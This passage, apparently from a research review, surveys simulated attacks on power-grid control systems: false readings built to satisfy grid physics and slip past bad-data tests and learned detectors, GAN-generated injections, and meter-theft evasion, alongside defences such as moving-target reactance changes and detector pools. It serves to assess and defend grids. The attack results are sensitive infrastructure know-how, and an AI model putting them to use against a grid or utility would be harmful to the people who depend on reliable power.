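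Madabhushi and Dewri also say that repeated attacks raise operating costs, although they report only load and frequency from this simulation. The idea comes from *BlackIoT*, where operators have to buy power from more expensive reserve generators. In its worst case, a 5% rise in demand, which needed a million air conditioners, increased the cost of running the Polish grid by about 20%. An extra 30 MW would be less than 0.2% of demand on that grid, so the added cost would probably be small.

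### What a missed household anomaly says about the grid

Grid operators can still notice an attack that a household detector misses. On Huang and colleagues' grid, the 1% rise in demand lowered the frequency by about 0.1 Hz within ten seconds, which operators would see even if every household detector failed. However, Soltan and colleagues point out that operators observe only the combined demand and cannot easily tell which homes are affected. Household detectors could help identify those homes.

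Detectors are less useful for stopping a sudden attack. In the simulated 10% rise in demand, load shedding began two and a half seconds after the attack started, so a detector that receives one reading a minute would usually raise its alarm after the most dangerous moment had passed. Detection could help more with overloaded lines, because cascades develop over minutes or hours and operators might have time to respond.

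The household detection rates do not reflect this difference. The initial jump in load matters most for the frequency, and the networks detect it well. By the time a network has adapted to the higher load, the grid's own controls have usually had several minutes to respond. A detector with a low detection rate over a long attack may therefore still have detected the part that could have destabilised the grid.

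These results do not show that 30 MW is harmless everywhere. Soltan and colleagues represent each local distribution network as a single load, and Huang and colleagues leave out the details of these networks. The same extra demand could be a much larger share of what local equipment carries, and the simulations do not test whether that equipment could handle the extra load.

A missed anomaly in one household is very weak evidence of danger to the transmission grid. It shows that an attacker might manipulate that home's demand without triggering its detector. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how many homes the attacker could control at once, what share of the grid's demand those homes represent, and how the grid's protections would respond.

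## Simulated transmission grids: attacks that obey physics and evade a learned detector

Demand attacks change how much power people use, but an attacker can instead falsify the readings that substations send to the control centre. These false readings go undetected only if they pass both the bad-data test and any learned detector. Researchers have built such attacks on simulated grids, and the learned detectors missed most of them. How worrying this is depends on what the attacker is assumed to know and how much an undetected attack distorts the operator's view of the grid.

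### Why image-style changes usually fail

The gradient-sign methods come from image recognition, where an attacker can change any pixel without regard to the others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a red traffic light for a green one after a single pixel in a corner changes. Grid readings must be consistent with one another under the laws of physics, and they come from scattered meters that an attacker rarely controls all at once.

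On the 14-bus grid, J averages about 45 and the threshold is about 70. If an attacker moves every reading up or down by k times its meter's typical error, in a pattern unrelated to the grid's equations, J rises by 45k² on average. At k = 0.75 the average J reaches the threshold, and the test flags about half of the attacked snapshots. At k = 1 it flags about nine in ten. The attacker therefore has to keep each change smaller than the meter's typical error.

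Meters outside the attacker's control make this harder still, because the altered readings have to agree with those as well.

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) applied the basic iterative method, an image-style attack, to a simulated 300-bus grid. They changed the reported power at buses under the attacker's control but left the voltage and line-flow readings as they were. The largest-residual test flagged about two-thirds of the attacked snapshots. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems (2026)* similarly concludes that FGSM could not be both highly effective and stealthy on grid data.

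The constraints can also protect the detector. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which power balance, power limits and the bad-data test made a model that assesses grid security harder to fool. In another study they cite, adding the power-balance rule made no difference once the researchers had accounted for limits on generation and load. The constraints limit the attacker's choices, but how much this helps depends on the model and the grid.

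### The constrained problem

Let z be the honest measurements and a a false injection that the learned detector would flag. The attacker looks for a further change, d, that solves

minimise ‖d‖ subject to

- the learned detector classifies z + a + d as normal,
- the residual of z + a + d is at most τ,
- d is zero at every meter the attacker cannot alter.

If the attacker did not have to minimise d, setting d = −a would be a trivial solution, since it cancels the attack and restores the original readings, which pass both tests. If even the smallest acceptable d is nearly as large as a, the attacker may have to give up most of the intended effect to avoid detection.

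The first two conditions express each detector's tolerance as a threshold. Raising either threshold lets more changes pass, although τ makes no difference to an attacker who can keep a and d fully consistent with the grid model.

Zhang and colleagues add two requirements that the formula leaves out. The attacker has to finish the calculation before the readings are out of date, and the false readings have to change a decision about how the grid operates as well as fool the model.

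### ConAML: limited knowledge of the detector

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, were among the earlier researchers to build these limits into an attack on grid detectors. The name stands for constrained adversarial machine learning. Their most limited attacker worked under three constraints:

1. Knowledge: the attacker cannot see the detector or the readings of meters outside their control.
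2. Physics: the false readings must satisfy the linear equations of the grid.
3. Time: the attacker must finish within one sampling period, typically 2 to 4 seconds in a control centre.

They simulated a 39-bus grid and trained neural networks on the flows through its 46 lines. The defender's network classified 98.3% of the test readings correctly. The attacker could alter 10, 13 or 15 of the readings. When the attacker had no access to the defender's network, they trained a substitute on similar data. The table gives the share of false readings that the defender's network still flagged.

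| What the attacker knows | 10 meters | 13 meters | 15 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector and all readings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The detector, but only the readings under their control | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| All readings, but not the detector | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Only the readings under their control | 14% | 4% | 28% |

Knowing the detector helped attackers more than knowing the other meters' readings. Oddly, attackers who did not know the detector did better when they also lacked the other readings. This may be because they had to find a change that worked for many possible readings, and such a change is probably more likely to fool an unfamiliar detector. Controlling more meters did not reliably lower the detection rate, which Li and colleagues attribute to the different physical constraints in each case.

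They also tested a rival method, in which an autoencoder reshapes false readings to resemble normal ones. The learned detector flagged none of these readings, so the attack would have looked perfect if judged by that detector alone. But over 90% of the readings broke the grid's equations, so the bad-data test would have removed them.

The attacker in the last row of the table has limited knowledge of the detector but knows the grid's physical constraints exactly, because the test takes them directly from H, the matrix that describes the grid's layout and lines. Li and colleagues argue that attackers could estimate such constraints from the readings they observe, and that the system's built-in tolerance for noise would hide small errors in the estimates. That is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

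The calculation took the most limited attacker 0.13 to 0.21 seconds, so time was not an obstacle on a grid of this size.

### Searching among consistent attacks on a 14-bus grid

Hoque and colleagues restricted their attacker to injections of the form a = Hc, which leave the residual of the linear model unchanged, so only the learned detector could raise an alarm. That detector was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked snapshots of the 14-bus grid.

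This detector uses the measurements as well as the residuals, so it can still flag a consistent attack if the reported state is unusual.

Before the attacker adapted, the random forest had a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the normal and attacked classes) of 0.97. The attacker then submitted many candidate injections to the detector and kept those the detector scored as least likely to be attacks, which lowered macro-F1 to 0.33.

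That score is close to what a detector would get by calling every snapshot normal. If half of the test snapshots are attacks, such a detector has an F1 of 0.67 for the normal class and 0 for the attacked class, which averages to 0.33. The tested detector was therefore missing practically every attack.

However, the search, as Hoque and colleagues describe it, sets an upper limit on the size of c but no lower limit. The attacker could therefore evade the detector partly by making the attack smaller, and the result does not show how much false shift remained.

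A second version of the test avoids this problem by fixing a target error in the estimated state and letting the attacker adjust only the rest of the injection. Some lines in this version have no meters. The detector's macro-F1 was 0.89 without evasion, and it detected 26% of the adapted attacks. The 26% figure is more useful than 0.33 because the attacker had to preserve the intended error.

Hoque and colleagues then retrained the detector on consistent attacks, including some that the search had found. The detection rate rose to 53%, but macro-F1 without evasion fell from 0.89 to 0.84. With equal numbers of normal and attacked snapshots, that fall means roughly five more mistakes per hundred. Macro-F1 does not show how many of these were false alarms.

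Retraining did better here than ordinary adversarial training, which ignores the grid's equations, but the detector still caught only 53% of the attacks. A longer search might find more that it misses. The 53% is not directly comparable with the retrained MLP's 99% in the household experiments, because the models and types of attack differ, but it is the better guide to how well such a defence might work against an adaptive attacker.

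All of these attacks satisfy only the linear model, so an operator's nonlinear estimator might flag some of them.

### An attacker without the grid model

Islam and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no grid model and no access to the detectors, but who controls the sensors at some buses and has a record of their past readings. The attacker uses this record to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one generates false readings and the other is trained to distinguish them from normal ones. Through this training, the first network learns roughly how power and voltage vary together.

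The simulated grid has 300 buses, of which 87 have sensors. Islam and colleagues tested four levels of access, with hourly snapshots and a nonlinear state estimator:

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Buses | Attacked hours that a learned detector misses | Attacked hours that pass the J test | Misperceived demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 82% | 82% | 16% |
| 30% | 26 | 88% | 87% | 20% |
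| 60% | 52 | 89% | 88% | 23% |
| 100% | 87 | 78% | 77% | 31% |

The third column averages ten learned detectors. Over all four levels, they missed 84% of the hours under this attack, compared with 57% under the next best of the study's seven other attacks. The J test missed 83% and the largest-residual test missed 86%.

Both bad-data tests, which should pass about 95% of normal hours, flagged hours with these attacks roughly three times as often as normal ones. A lower threshold would catch some more attacks, because this attacker cannot make the readings fully consistent.

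The attack was easier to detect when the attacker controlled all the sensors than when they controlled 60%. The theory of consistent injections would suggest the opposite, but it assumes that the attacker knows H. An attacker who only approximates the grid's behaviour probably makes larger errors when altering more readings by larger amounts.

### Thresholds and differences between detectors

Islam and colleagues set each learned detector's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on normal data from a separate validation set. On the test data, the rate averaged 5.4%, or about 1.3 false alarms a day per detector with hourly snapshots.

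The ten detectors differ widely, which their average does not show. The table gives detection rates for three kinds of attack, averaged over the four levels of access. The random attack multiplies all the reported power values the attacker controls by the same random factor.

| Detector | Random attack | Basic iterative method | GAN attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Graph network | 10% | 10% | 13% |
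| Graph network with physics checks | 95% | 88% | 19% |
| Graph transformer with physics checks | 97% | 96% | 26% |

A graph network passes information between connected buses, so it can use the layout of the grid. The versions with physics checks also measure how well the readings fit the power-flow equations. These checks helped greatly against the two attacks that don't account for physics, but much less against the GAN attack, which had learned to satisfy most of the same relationships.

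The random forest flagged about as many attacked hours as normal ones, so it did no better than chance against this attack. The graph transformer did best, but it still missed 74% of the attacked hours. Islam and colleagues had trained every detector on labelled examples of all eight kinds of attack, including this one, so unfamiliarity does not explain these results.

Lowering the thresholds would probably not help much. Islam and colleagues report an average AUROC of 59%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked hour scores higher than a randomly chosen normal hour, so random guessing would give 50%. When the scores overlap this much, a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag a large share of normal hours.

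A control centre would use a learned detector together with the bad-data test, so an attacker has to evade both in the same hour. Islam and colleagues report the evasion rate for each detector separately, but these rates set limits on the combined rate. Between 68% and 83% of attacked hours would pass both the J test and an average learned detector, or 57% to 74% with the graph transformer. The lower figures apply if the two detectors catch different attacks.

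The rates also describe single hours, not whole attacks. If an attack lasted three days, an average detector would raise about 11 alarms, compared with 4 in three normal days. No single alarm would mean much, but an operator who counted them might notice the increase. An attacker who wanted to mislead the control centre for only an hour or two would not face this problem.

### Why evasion alone overstates an attack

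If a detector has a 5% false alarm rate, an attacker who changes nothing "evades" it 95% of the time. A high evasion rate therefore needs to be reported with a measure of what the attack achieved.

Islam and colleagues measure how far the attack distorts estimated demand by adding up the errors at each bus, ignoring their signs, and dividing by the grid's actual demand. Suppose two buses each use 100 MW, and an attack changes the control centre's estimates to 110 MW and 90 MW. The errors add up to 20 MW, so the misperceived demand is 10%, although the estimated total is still correct.

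The stealth-impact score is the average misperception multiplied by the evasion rate. The GAN attack misplaced 22% of demand on average, about 4.1 GW, and scored 18.7%. The best of the other attacks scored 5.6%.

| Attack | Misperceived demand | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GAN attack by Islam and colleagues | 22% | 18.7% |
| GAN that generates readings without a physics model | 150% | 5.6% |
| Basic iterative method | About 5% | 2.7% |
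| Shifting reported load between buses | 12% | 0.5% |

The figure for the basic iterative method is an estimate from its score and its evasion rate. This attack evaded the learned detectors more than half the time, but it distorted the demand only a little. The attack in the last row distorted the demand more than twice as much, but most detectors caught it almost every time.

The score multiplies the average misperception by the evasion rate, so it does not show whether the damaging hours were also the undetected ones. Suppose an attack distorts demand by 40% in half of the hours, and the detector flags all of them. In the other half, the attack distorts nothing and goes undetected. The average misperception is 20% and the evasion rate is 50%, so the score is 10% even though no harmful hour escaped detection.

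Very large distortions can also inflate the score. When the attacker controlled every sensor, the GAN without a physics model scored 22.4%, almost as high as the 23.9% for the attack by Islam and colleagues. The learned detectors missed the GAN's attack in only 12% of the hours, so the errors in estimated demand must have added up to nearly twice the grid's total demand, which an operator would almost certainly notice without a detector.

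The positive and negative errors behind the misplaced 4.1 GW mostly cancelled out, and the average error that might affect the next generation schedule was only about 15 MW in either direction. A false picture of where demand lies could still lead operators to overload a line or hold reserves in the wrong place. Islam and colleagues did not simulate those decisions, so the score measures how badly the control centre is misinformed, not the effect on the grid.

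### What the attackers could see and change

The three experiments make different assumptions about access:

| Simulated grid | Knowledge of the grid | Knowledge of the detector | Readings the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | Exact linear constraints | From full access to none, with a substitute model | 10 to 15 of 46 |
| 14 buses | Complete linear model | None in advance, but can query it | Any that the injection requires |
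| 300 buses | None, learns from past readings | None | Those from 9 to 87 of the 87 buses with sensors |

The 14-bus attacker is the least realistic, because someone who can submit trial readings to a control centre's detector and see its scores has probably already broken into the control centre. The experiment is more useful as a stress test of how much a detector depends on the attacker not knowing how it will respond.

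The 300-bus attacker most resembles an outsider, but still needs a great deal of access. Islam and colleagues used 70% of a year's data for training, or about eight months of hourly readings. An attacker would have to collect a comparable record from every compromised sensor and then alter all those sensors' readings at the same time. Even the lowest level of access requires control of the equipment at nine buses. The likelihood of gaining that control depends on the security of the substations and networks, which the simulation leaves out.

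### What synthetic loads can show

The electrical side of these simulations is fairly dependable. Real grids obey the same power-flow equations, so an injection that leaves the residual unchanged in a simulation would also do so in practice if the attacker's model were correct. The simulations are also good evidence that some readings can satisfy the equations without triggering a particular detector.

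Detection rates carry over less well to real grids, because a learned detector measures how unusual a state is compared with normal operation. In the 14-bus test, Hoque and colleagues simulated normal operation by drawing voltage angles at random. On a real grid, the angles depend on weather, working hours and the generation schedule. The macro-F1 of 0.97 before evasion therefore depends on how far the attacks lie outside an artificial range.

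Islam and colleagues came closer to real conditions by using a year of hourly demand from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States. The changes in total demand were therefore realistic, but they still had to invent how the total was divided among the buses, using typical patterns for homes, businesses and industry in six zones and adding random variation. The attack works mainly by misrepresenting that division, so detecting it depends most on the synthetic part of the data. Real local demand might be more irregular and hide the attack better, or it might follow patterns that a detector could learn and the attacker would miss.

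They also kept the grid layout fixed and took the training and test hours from the same year. In practice, operators change the layout when they switch lines in and out for maintenance. This would make the attacker's learned relationships less accurate, but it could also trigger false alarms in a detector trained on the old layout. If the operator responded by raising the detection threshold, the attacker would regain some ability to evade the detector.

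Larger or more varied tests are still uncommon. *GenAI-FDIA (2026)*, another study of generated attacks, used simulated grids with 14 and 30 buses. It does not compare its results numerically with those of two similar methods because their code was not public. Without shared code and data, it is hard to tell whether one attack evades detection more often because it is better or because it was tested against detectors that were easier to fool.

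## Simulated transmission grids: defences other than a tighter threshold

A fully consistent false injection leaves the residual unchanged, so no setting of the bad-data threshold can catch it. Researchers have therefore tried other defences on simulated grids. Some measure a quantity that the injection changes, while others alter the grid or the detector so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. A recent proposal is meant to reduce the error caused by attacks that go undetected. Several of these defences did very well, but mostly against attackers who had not adjusted to them.

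### Why a forecast misses a slow attack

Hoque and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses the exact nonlinear form of the attack to shift the estimate of one voltage angle. They first tried to detect it with a test that forecasts the next estimate by adding the angle's current trend to its current level. The test divides each forecast error by its normal size, keeps a running total of these scaled errors, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

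A sudden 4-degree shift in the angle puts the forecast off by 4 degrees and triggers the alarm almost immediately. But if the attacker adds only 0.02 degrees at each step, the trend adjusts to the increase and the running total stays low however long the attack lasts.

This is a form of tolerance over time, since the test accepts a large total shift if the attacker introduces it slowly enough. Ramps similarly made attacks harder to detect in the household experiments.

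### Measuring the distance from normal operation

The second test measures how far the estimate lies from the grid's normal states, regardless of how fast it changes. This is possible because voltages and angles do not vary independently. When demand rises across a region, many of them change together in much the same pattern each time. In the 14-bus simulation, six such patterns were enough to describe the normal variation of all 27 estimated quantities.

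The test works as follows:

1. Collect state estimates from a period without attacks.
2. For each voltage and angle, subtract the average and divide by the typical variation, so that all of them are on the same scale.
3. Find the main patterns in which they vary together, using a standard method called principal component analysis, and keep the strongest few.
4. For each new estimate, find the closest state that these patterns can produce and measure the distance to it.
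5. Keep a running total of unusually large distances and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

The distance in step 4 is

ρ = ‖(I − P)q‖

where q is the new estimate on the common scale, P is the matrix that finds the closest normal state, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves q as it is.

Suppose a grid has only two angles, which normally rise and fall by equal amounts. If both are 1 unit above average, the distance to the closest normal state is zero. If an attacker then raises the first to 2, the closest normal state has both angles at 1.5, so the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. The distance is the same whether the attacker added the extra unit in one step or in fifty. A slow attack takes longer to reach a detectable size, but the test does not adapt to the gradual change.

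If the operator keeps all 27 patterns, every possible state counts as normal and the test detects nothing. With three or fewer, the patterns do not describe normal operation well enough and detection gets worse. Between 4 and 20, the detection of slow attacks on the 14-bus grid hardly changed. Hoque and colleagues chose the number by checking how well the patterns described held-back attack-free data, which gave 6 patterns on this grid and 8 on a 118-bus grid with 235 estimated quantities. A common rule, keeping enough patterns to cover 99.9% of the variation, would have kept 165 on the larger grid because that variation includes noise in the estimates, and the false alarm rate would have been far from its target.

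### Results for slow ramps

The table shows the share of attacks that each test detected, with 50 simulated attacks at each speed:

| Shift added per step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Distance test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Distance test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

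Hoque and colleagues set both tests to a target of 5% false alarms. On separate attack-free runs of the 14-bus grid, the false-alarm rate was 4.5% for the forecast test and 5.3% for the distance test. On the 118-bus grid, the rates were 6.7% and 1.1%, so the distance test did not gain its advantage there by raising more alarms. However, the 1.1% represents one alarm in 90 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

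These rates are per run, not per snapshot. A run on the 118-bus grid lasts 40 steps, so a 5% rate means about one false alarm every 800 steps. That would be one every 53 minutes with a new estimate every four seconds, or one about every three days with an estimate every five minutes.

On the 14-bus grid, a single estimate stands out once the false shift reaches about 0.36 degrees, when the distance exceeds its normal level by three standard deviations. An attacker who adds 0.02 degrees per step reaches that shift after 18 steps. Every attack ran long enough to pass it, since the shift had grown to about 0.46 degrees by the end of the run.

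The running total also catches smaller shifts if they persist. The distance test detected a constant shift of 0.25 degrees in 100% of trials and one of 0.10 degrees in 50%. The forecast test detected the same shifts in 50% and 8% of trials, respectively.

These errors are small: on the example line that carried 174 MW at a difference of 10 degrees, a false shift of 0.36 degrees changes the calculated flow by about 6 MW, compared with 68 MW for the 4-degree shift that the bad-data test missed every time. The distance test therefore tightly limits the error an attacker can introduce, which the bad-data threshold could not limit at all.

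The limit is less certain on the larger grid. A simplified calculation had predicted that the distance test would catch nearly every attack at 0.02 degrees a step, but in the full simulation it caught 24 of 50 (48%). The estimates are noisier on this grid, and the shift may not have grown large enough before the runs ended. Hoque and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they have not worked out the equivalent of the 0.36 degrees for 118 buses. If they are right, monitoring for longer would raise the detection rate. The forecast test would gain much less from extra time, since its errors stay small throughout the ramp.

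Combining the two tests did not always help. A test that takes the higher of the two scores detected 40% of the slowest attacks on the 118-bus grid, less than the distance test alone. Its threshold has to allow for false alarms from both tests, which probably made it less sensitive.

### The coordinated attack that could still pass

In the example with two angles, an attacker who raises both by 1 unit moves the estimate to another normal state, so the distance stays at zero. On a larger grid, the attacker would have to imitate a whole pattern, such as the one a regional rise in demand produces.

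That is much harder than shifting one angle, because the attacker would need to know the normal patterns and falsify readings at many more buses. Choosing a convenient target would not be enough. On the 14-bus grid, an average of 88% of a shift in a single voltage or angle (measured by its square) lies outside the normal patterns, and the share is at least 63% even in the case most favourable to the attacker.

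Hoque and colleagues named the coordinated attack as a weakness but did not test it. Their attacker knew the full grid model and the current state, and could alter every reading the injection required. The attacker varied the speed of the attack, which is an effective way to evade the forecast test, but did nothing to evade the distance test. The 100% detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who falsifies one angle and does not try to evade the distance test. A coordinated attacker might still have to proceed slowly, because the forecast test could detect a sudden jump from one normal state to another.

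The simulated loads followed a common slow cycle with random fluctuations at each bus. Describing real loads would probably take somewhat more patterns. Maintenance could be a bigger problem, as it is for other learned detectors, because taking a line out of service changes how the angles vary together. The simulation varied only the loads, not the grid's layout.

### Changing the grid

An attacker needs an accurate grid model to build a consistent injection, so the operator can defend the grid by changing it from time to time. This is called moving-target defence. Chen and colleagues simulated a version that adjusts the reactance of some lines. Reactance is a line's opposition to alternating current, and together with the angle difference it determines how much power flows. Some lines already have devices that can adjust it. Each adjustment changes the matrix H, so an injection a = Hc that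 the attacker built with the old matrix no longer fits the new one.

Suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations and carry 50 MW each. An attacker can make the angle difference look 10% larger by adding 5 MW to both flow readings, which still agree with each other. The operator then raises the reactance of the second line by 25%. The same 100 MW now splits into 55.6 MW and 44.4 MW, and the second line should carry 80% as much as the first. If the attacker still adds 5 MW to both readings, the readings become 60.6 MW and 49.4 MW, and the second is 1 MW too high to match the first.

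Meter noise could easily hide 1 MW. To expose the attack reliably, the operator has to change the reactances more, which moves the grid away from its cheapest operating point. Chen and colleagues measure the change by the angle between the injections that would be consistent before and after it. At an angle of 0.15, the bad-data test alone flagged only 9% of the attacks on a 14-bus grid, 2% on a 30-bus grid and 5% on a 118-bus grid. At 0.4, it flagged more than 99% on the 14-bus grid, but the cost of generation rose by 1.6%.

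### Randomising or replacing the detector

The attacks in these tests also had to evade a learned detector, which an operator can change more cheaply than the grid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), the group that had built the ConAML attack, made an early attempt at this in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*. They added zeros at random before and after the readings that enter the neural network.

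Their simulated 118-bus grid supplied 186 readings. If the network has 190 inputs, the readings can start in any of five places, and four zeros fill the remaining inputs. During training, the network learns to recognise false readings wherever they start. An attack that someone has calculated for one starting place may fail in the others. If it always failed there, the network would detect four attacks out of five, or in general

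1 − 1 / (P − m + 1)

with m readings and P inputs. The measured detection rates did not follow this formula, because some attacks worked in several places. They did rise markedly with just one or two zeros. Without the zeros, the network had flagged between 1% and 19% of the attacks, depending on the meters involved.

The attacker in these tests knew the grid model and the network and could alter 75 to 90 of the readings, but could not know where the readings would start and did not adapt to this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could search for a change that works in many starting places at once, which might defeat the defence. They expect such an attack to take more effort and inject less false data, but they did not test it.

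The zeros also lowered the network's accuracy from 98.9% to about 96%, and its detection rate for ordinary false injections from 98.6% to about 95%. About half of the test readings were normal, so the false alarm rate must have risen from roughly 0.8% to 3%. With a snapshot every four seconds, that is an increase from about 170 to 650 false alarms a day.

Adding random noise has a similar drawback. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector that classifies many noisy copies of the same input and takes a majority vote. They divided recorded data into half-second windows and let the attacker query the detector and edit its inputs directly. The vote raised macro-F1 under attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but the detector then flagged 9.1% of normal windows, or about 11 false alarms a minute. The attacker in this test did adapt to the defence, though the edits did not have to be physically possible.

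Chen and colleagues replaced the single network with a pool of ten. They copied a trained network ten times, changed each copy's weights at random by up to 10%, and retrained the copies on false injections of different sizes. Some copies also underwent adversarial training. The networks vote on each snapshot, so an attack that fools one or two of them is still likely to fail. The operator replaces the whole pool at regular intervals, before an attacker can learn how it behaves.

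### Detection and cost of the combined defence

On the 14-bus grid, a pool could make up for a smaller change of reactance:

| Defence | Attacks detected | Preparation time | Rise in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, six with adversarial training | 94% | 64 minutes | None |
| Reactance change of 0.4, bad-data test only | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Reactance change of 0.4, one retrained network | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
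| Reactance change of 0.35, ten networks | Over 99% | 18 minutes | 0.96% |
| Reactance change of 0.15, ten networks, one with adversarial training | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

The version in the last row also detected more than 99% of the attacks on the 30-bus and 118-bus grids. It worked against larger injections too, and attackers who tried to hide these lost more of the intended effect.

For a grid that spends a billion dollars a year on generation, 0.1% is a million dollars and 1.6% is 16 million. Chen and colleagues placed devices that change the reactance on seven of the 14-bus grid's 20 lines. They leave out the cost of these devices because they assume the grid already has them, so a utility without them would have to buy them first.

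Preparation time is less of an obstacle, because the operator chooses the next reactance setting and can train the new pool before switching to it. On the 118-bus grid with the nonlinear model, training ten networks, one of them adversarially, would take about an hour and a half. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that changing the reactances every few hours is enough to keep an attacker from learning them.

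The attacker in these tests knew everything about the old grid model and the original network, but nothing about the new reactances or the pool. Chen and colleagues also tested defences that stay the same after installation, including two kinds of adversarial training, and these detected none of the attacks. But these defences faced an attacker who kept probing the current detector and adjusting to it, while the moving defence faced attacks built on outdated information. The gap between 0% and 99% therefore reflects the attackers' knowledge as well as the quality of the defences.

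The difference arises because a moving defence is meant to keep the attacker's information out of date, and the 99% measures how well the defence works when that information is out of date. It doesn't cover cases where an attacker learns the new settings before the next change, which someone with access to the control centre might be able to do immediately.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report only a combined accuracy, above 99%, for a mixture of normal snapshots and ordinary false injections. If half of the mixture was normal, the false alarm rate could be up to 2%. At one snapshot every four seconds, that is about 430 false alarms a day, which would matter more to many operators than the added generation cost.

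They drew the load at each bus at random from 80% to 120% of its usual value. They expect real load data to give similar results because the detector evaluates each snapshot separately, without using their order. This argument is not very convincing, because loads at different buses are related even within a single snapshot, and those relations help determine what the detector learns to treat as normal.

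In August 2026, a task force of the engineering association IEEE supported moving defences, which change over time. Its *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* argues that fixed detectors suit power grids badly because constant monitoring gives an attacker a long time to observe the detector and learn how it responds. The report describes changing reactances, detectors and parts of the communication network, such as addresses and routes. Operators can make any of these changes on a schedule or in response to a suspicious event.

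The argument is reasonable, but the report adds no new measurements of how well varied detectors work. Chen and Lakshminarayana co-wrote both the report and the 2025 study, so the report is not independent support for the study's results. The report also suggests that knowing about a moving defence may discourage attackers, which simulations of this kind cannot test.

### Reducing the error from an undetected attack

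All of these defences try to detect the attack. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, instead try to reduce the error in the estimated state when false readings go undetected. They replace the usual state estimator with a neural network that calculates the voltages and angles from the power entering or leaving each bus.

The network is trained only on data without attacks, and is penalised for two kinds of error. The first is the difference between the voltages and angles it produces and the correct ones. The second is physical inconsistency, which is the difference between the cleaned-up power values it produces for each bus and the values that its voltages and angles imply under the power-flow equations. A network with this second penalty is called physics-informed.

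It is difficult to decide how much weight each penalty should get, because their sizes differ and change during training. If one is typically 4 and the other 0.01, simply adding them makes the network almost ignore the second. Falas and colleagues let the network learn the weights by minimising

Σ (½ · e^(−2s) · L + s)

with a separate s for each penalty L. There are four of these, for voltage, angle, active power and reactive power. For a given L, the sum is smallest when e^(−2s) equals 1/L. A penalty of 4 then gets a weight of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.01 a weight of 100, so both count equally. An extra term discourages the network from giving the physical penalties less total weight than the other two.

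The simulated attacker knew the layout and line data of a 118-bus grid and falsified readings within one connected area. The false readings had to satisfy the power-flow equations closely enough to keep the residuals below 95% of the largest residual in normal operation. They also had to leave the area's total power and its exchange with the rest of the grid almost unchanged. The attacker tried to move the state as far from the truth as possible within these limits. In a stricter version, the residuals also had to resemble their normal pattern.

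With learned weights, the average error was 55% lower than with fixed weights. It was 72% lower than in a version that used the final learned weights from the start, so adjusting the weights during training seems to matter. Both figures compare the network with other versions of itself, so they do not show how large the remaining error is in degrees or megawatts, or whether it is small enough for safe operation.

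The attacks were designed around the grid's physics and the residual limits, not this particular network, so an attacker who knew the network's weights might do more damage. The defence raises no alarms, so it has no false alarm rate, but it also doesn't warn the operator that the readings are false. A control centre would still need a detector alongside it.

The physical penalty alone cannot explain why the network resists these attacks, because the false readings also nearly satisfy the power-flow equations. Part of the protection may come from the training data, if the network tends to produce states like those it has seen before. That would help when an attacker reports an unusual state, but after a real line failure or sudden loss of generation, it could pull the estimate towards normal operation and lead the operator to underestimate the problem.

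## Recorded data and laboratory equipment: results closer to operation

Simulated grids leave out much of what makes real data hard to judge, such as irregular customers, missing readings and traffic that changes from hour to hour. Some researchers have therefore tested detectors on readings from real homes and traffic from substations. Others have used laboratory testbeds, or real-time simulators that compute a grid's currents as fast as a substation would measure them. The normal data in these tests are often more realistic than in the simulations described so far, but the attacks are still mostly artificial because recordings of real ones are rare.

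### Electricity theft in recorded meter data

In 2020, *SearchFromFree* measured how much electricity a thief could leave off the bill without triggering a detector. This is close to the measure Urbina and colleagues recommend for undetected attacks.

The researchers used half-hourly readings taken from more than 5,000 Irish customers in 2009 and 2010. They assumed these customers were honest and simulated thefts by altering half of a sample of 180,000 daily records. They scaled some days down to between 10% and 80% of the true consumption and set others to zero for part of the day. For the rest, they reported a flat average or reversed the order of the day's readings.

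Three kinds of neural network were then trained to classify a single day as normal or theft. The recurrent network did best, classifying 97.5% of days correctly with a false alarm rate of 2.6%, compared with 10% for the plain feed-forward network. At a utility with 5,000 customers, these rates would produce about 130 and 500 false alarms a day.

The simulated thief controls the meter and can report any reading that is not negative. The attack starts from a day with almost no consumption and changes the readings until the attacker's copy of the detector, or a substitute for it, classifies the day as normal. An average honest customer used 32.05 kWh a day, so the reported total shows how much goes unbilled:

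| Network | Attacker's knowledge | Detection rate | Reported per day | Share unbilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Full | 0.5% | 0.17 kWh | 99.5% |
| Convolutional | Full | 0.2% | 0.18 kWh | 99.4% |
| Feed-forward | Full | 0% | 0.76 kWh | 97.6% |
| Recurrent | Substitute model | 21% | 0.28 kWh | 99.1% |
| Convolutional | Substitute model | 31% | 1.59 kWh | 95.0% |
| Feed-forward | Substitute model | 0% | 0.75 kWh | 97.7% |

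A thief who multiplied every reading by the same factor did much worse. To go undetected more than about 65% of the time, this thief had to report over 20 kWh a day, which left at most 12 kWh a day unbilled.

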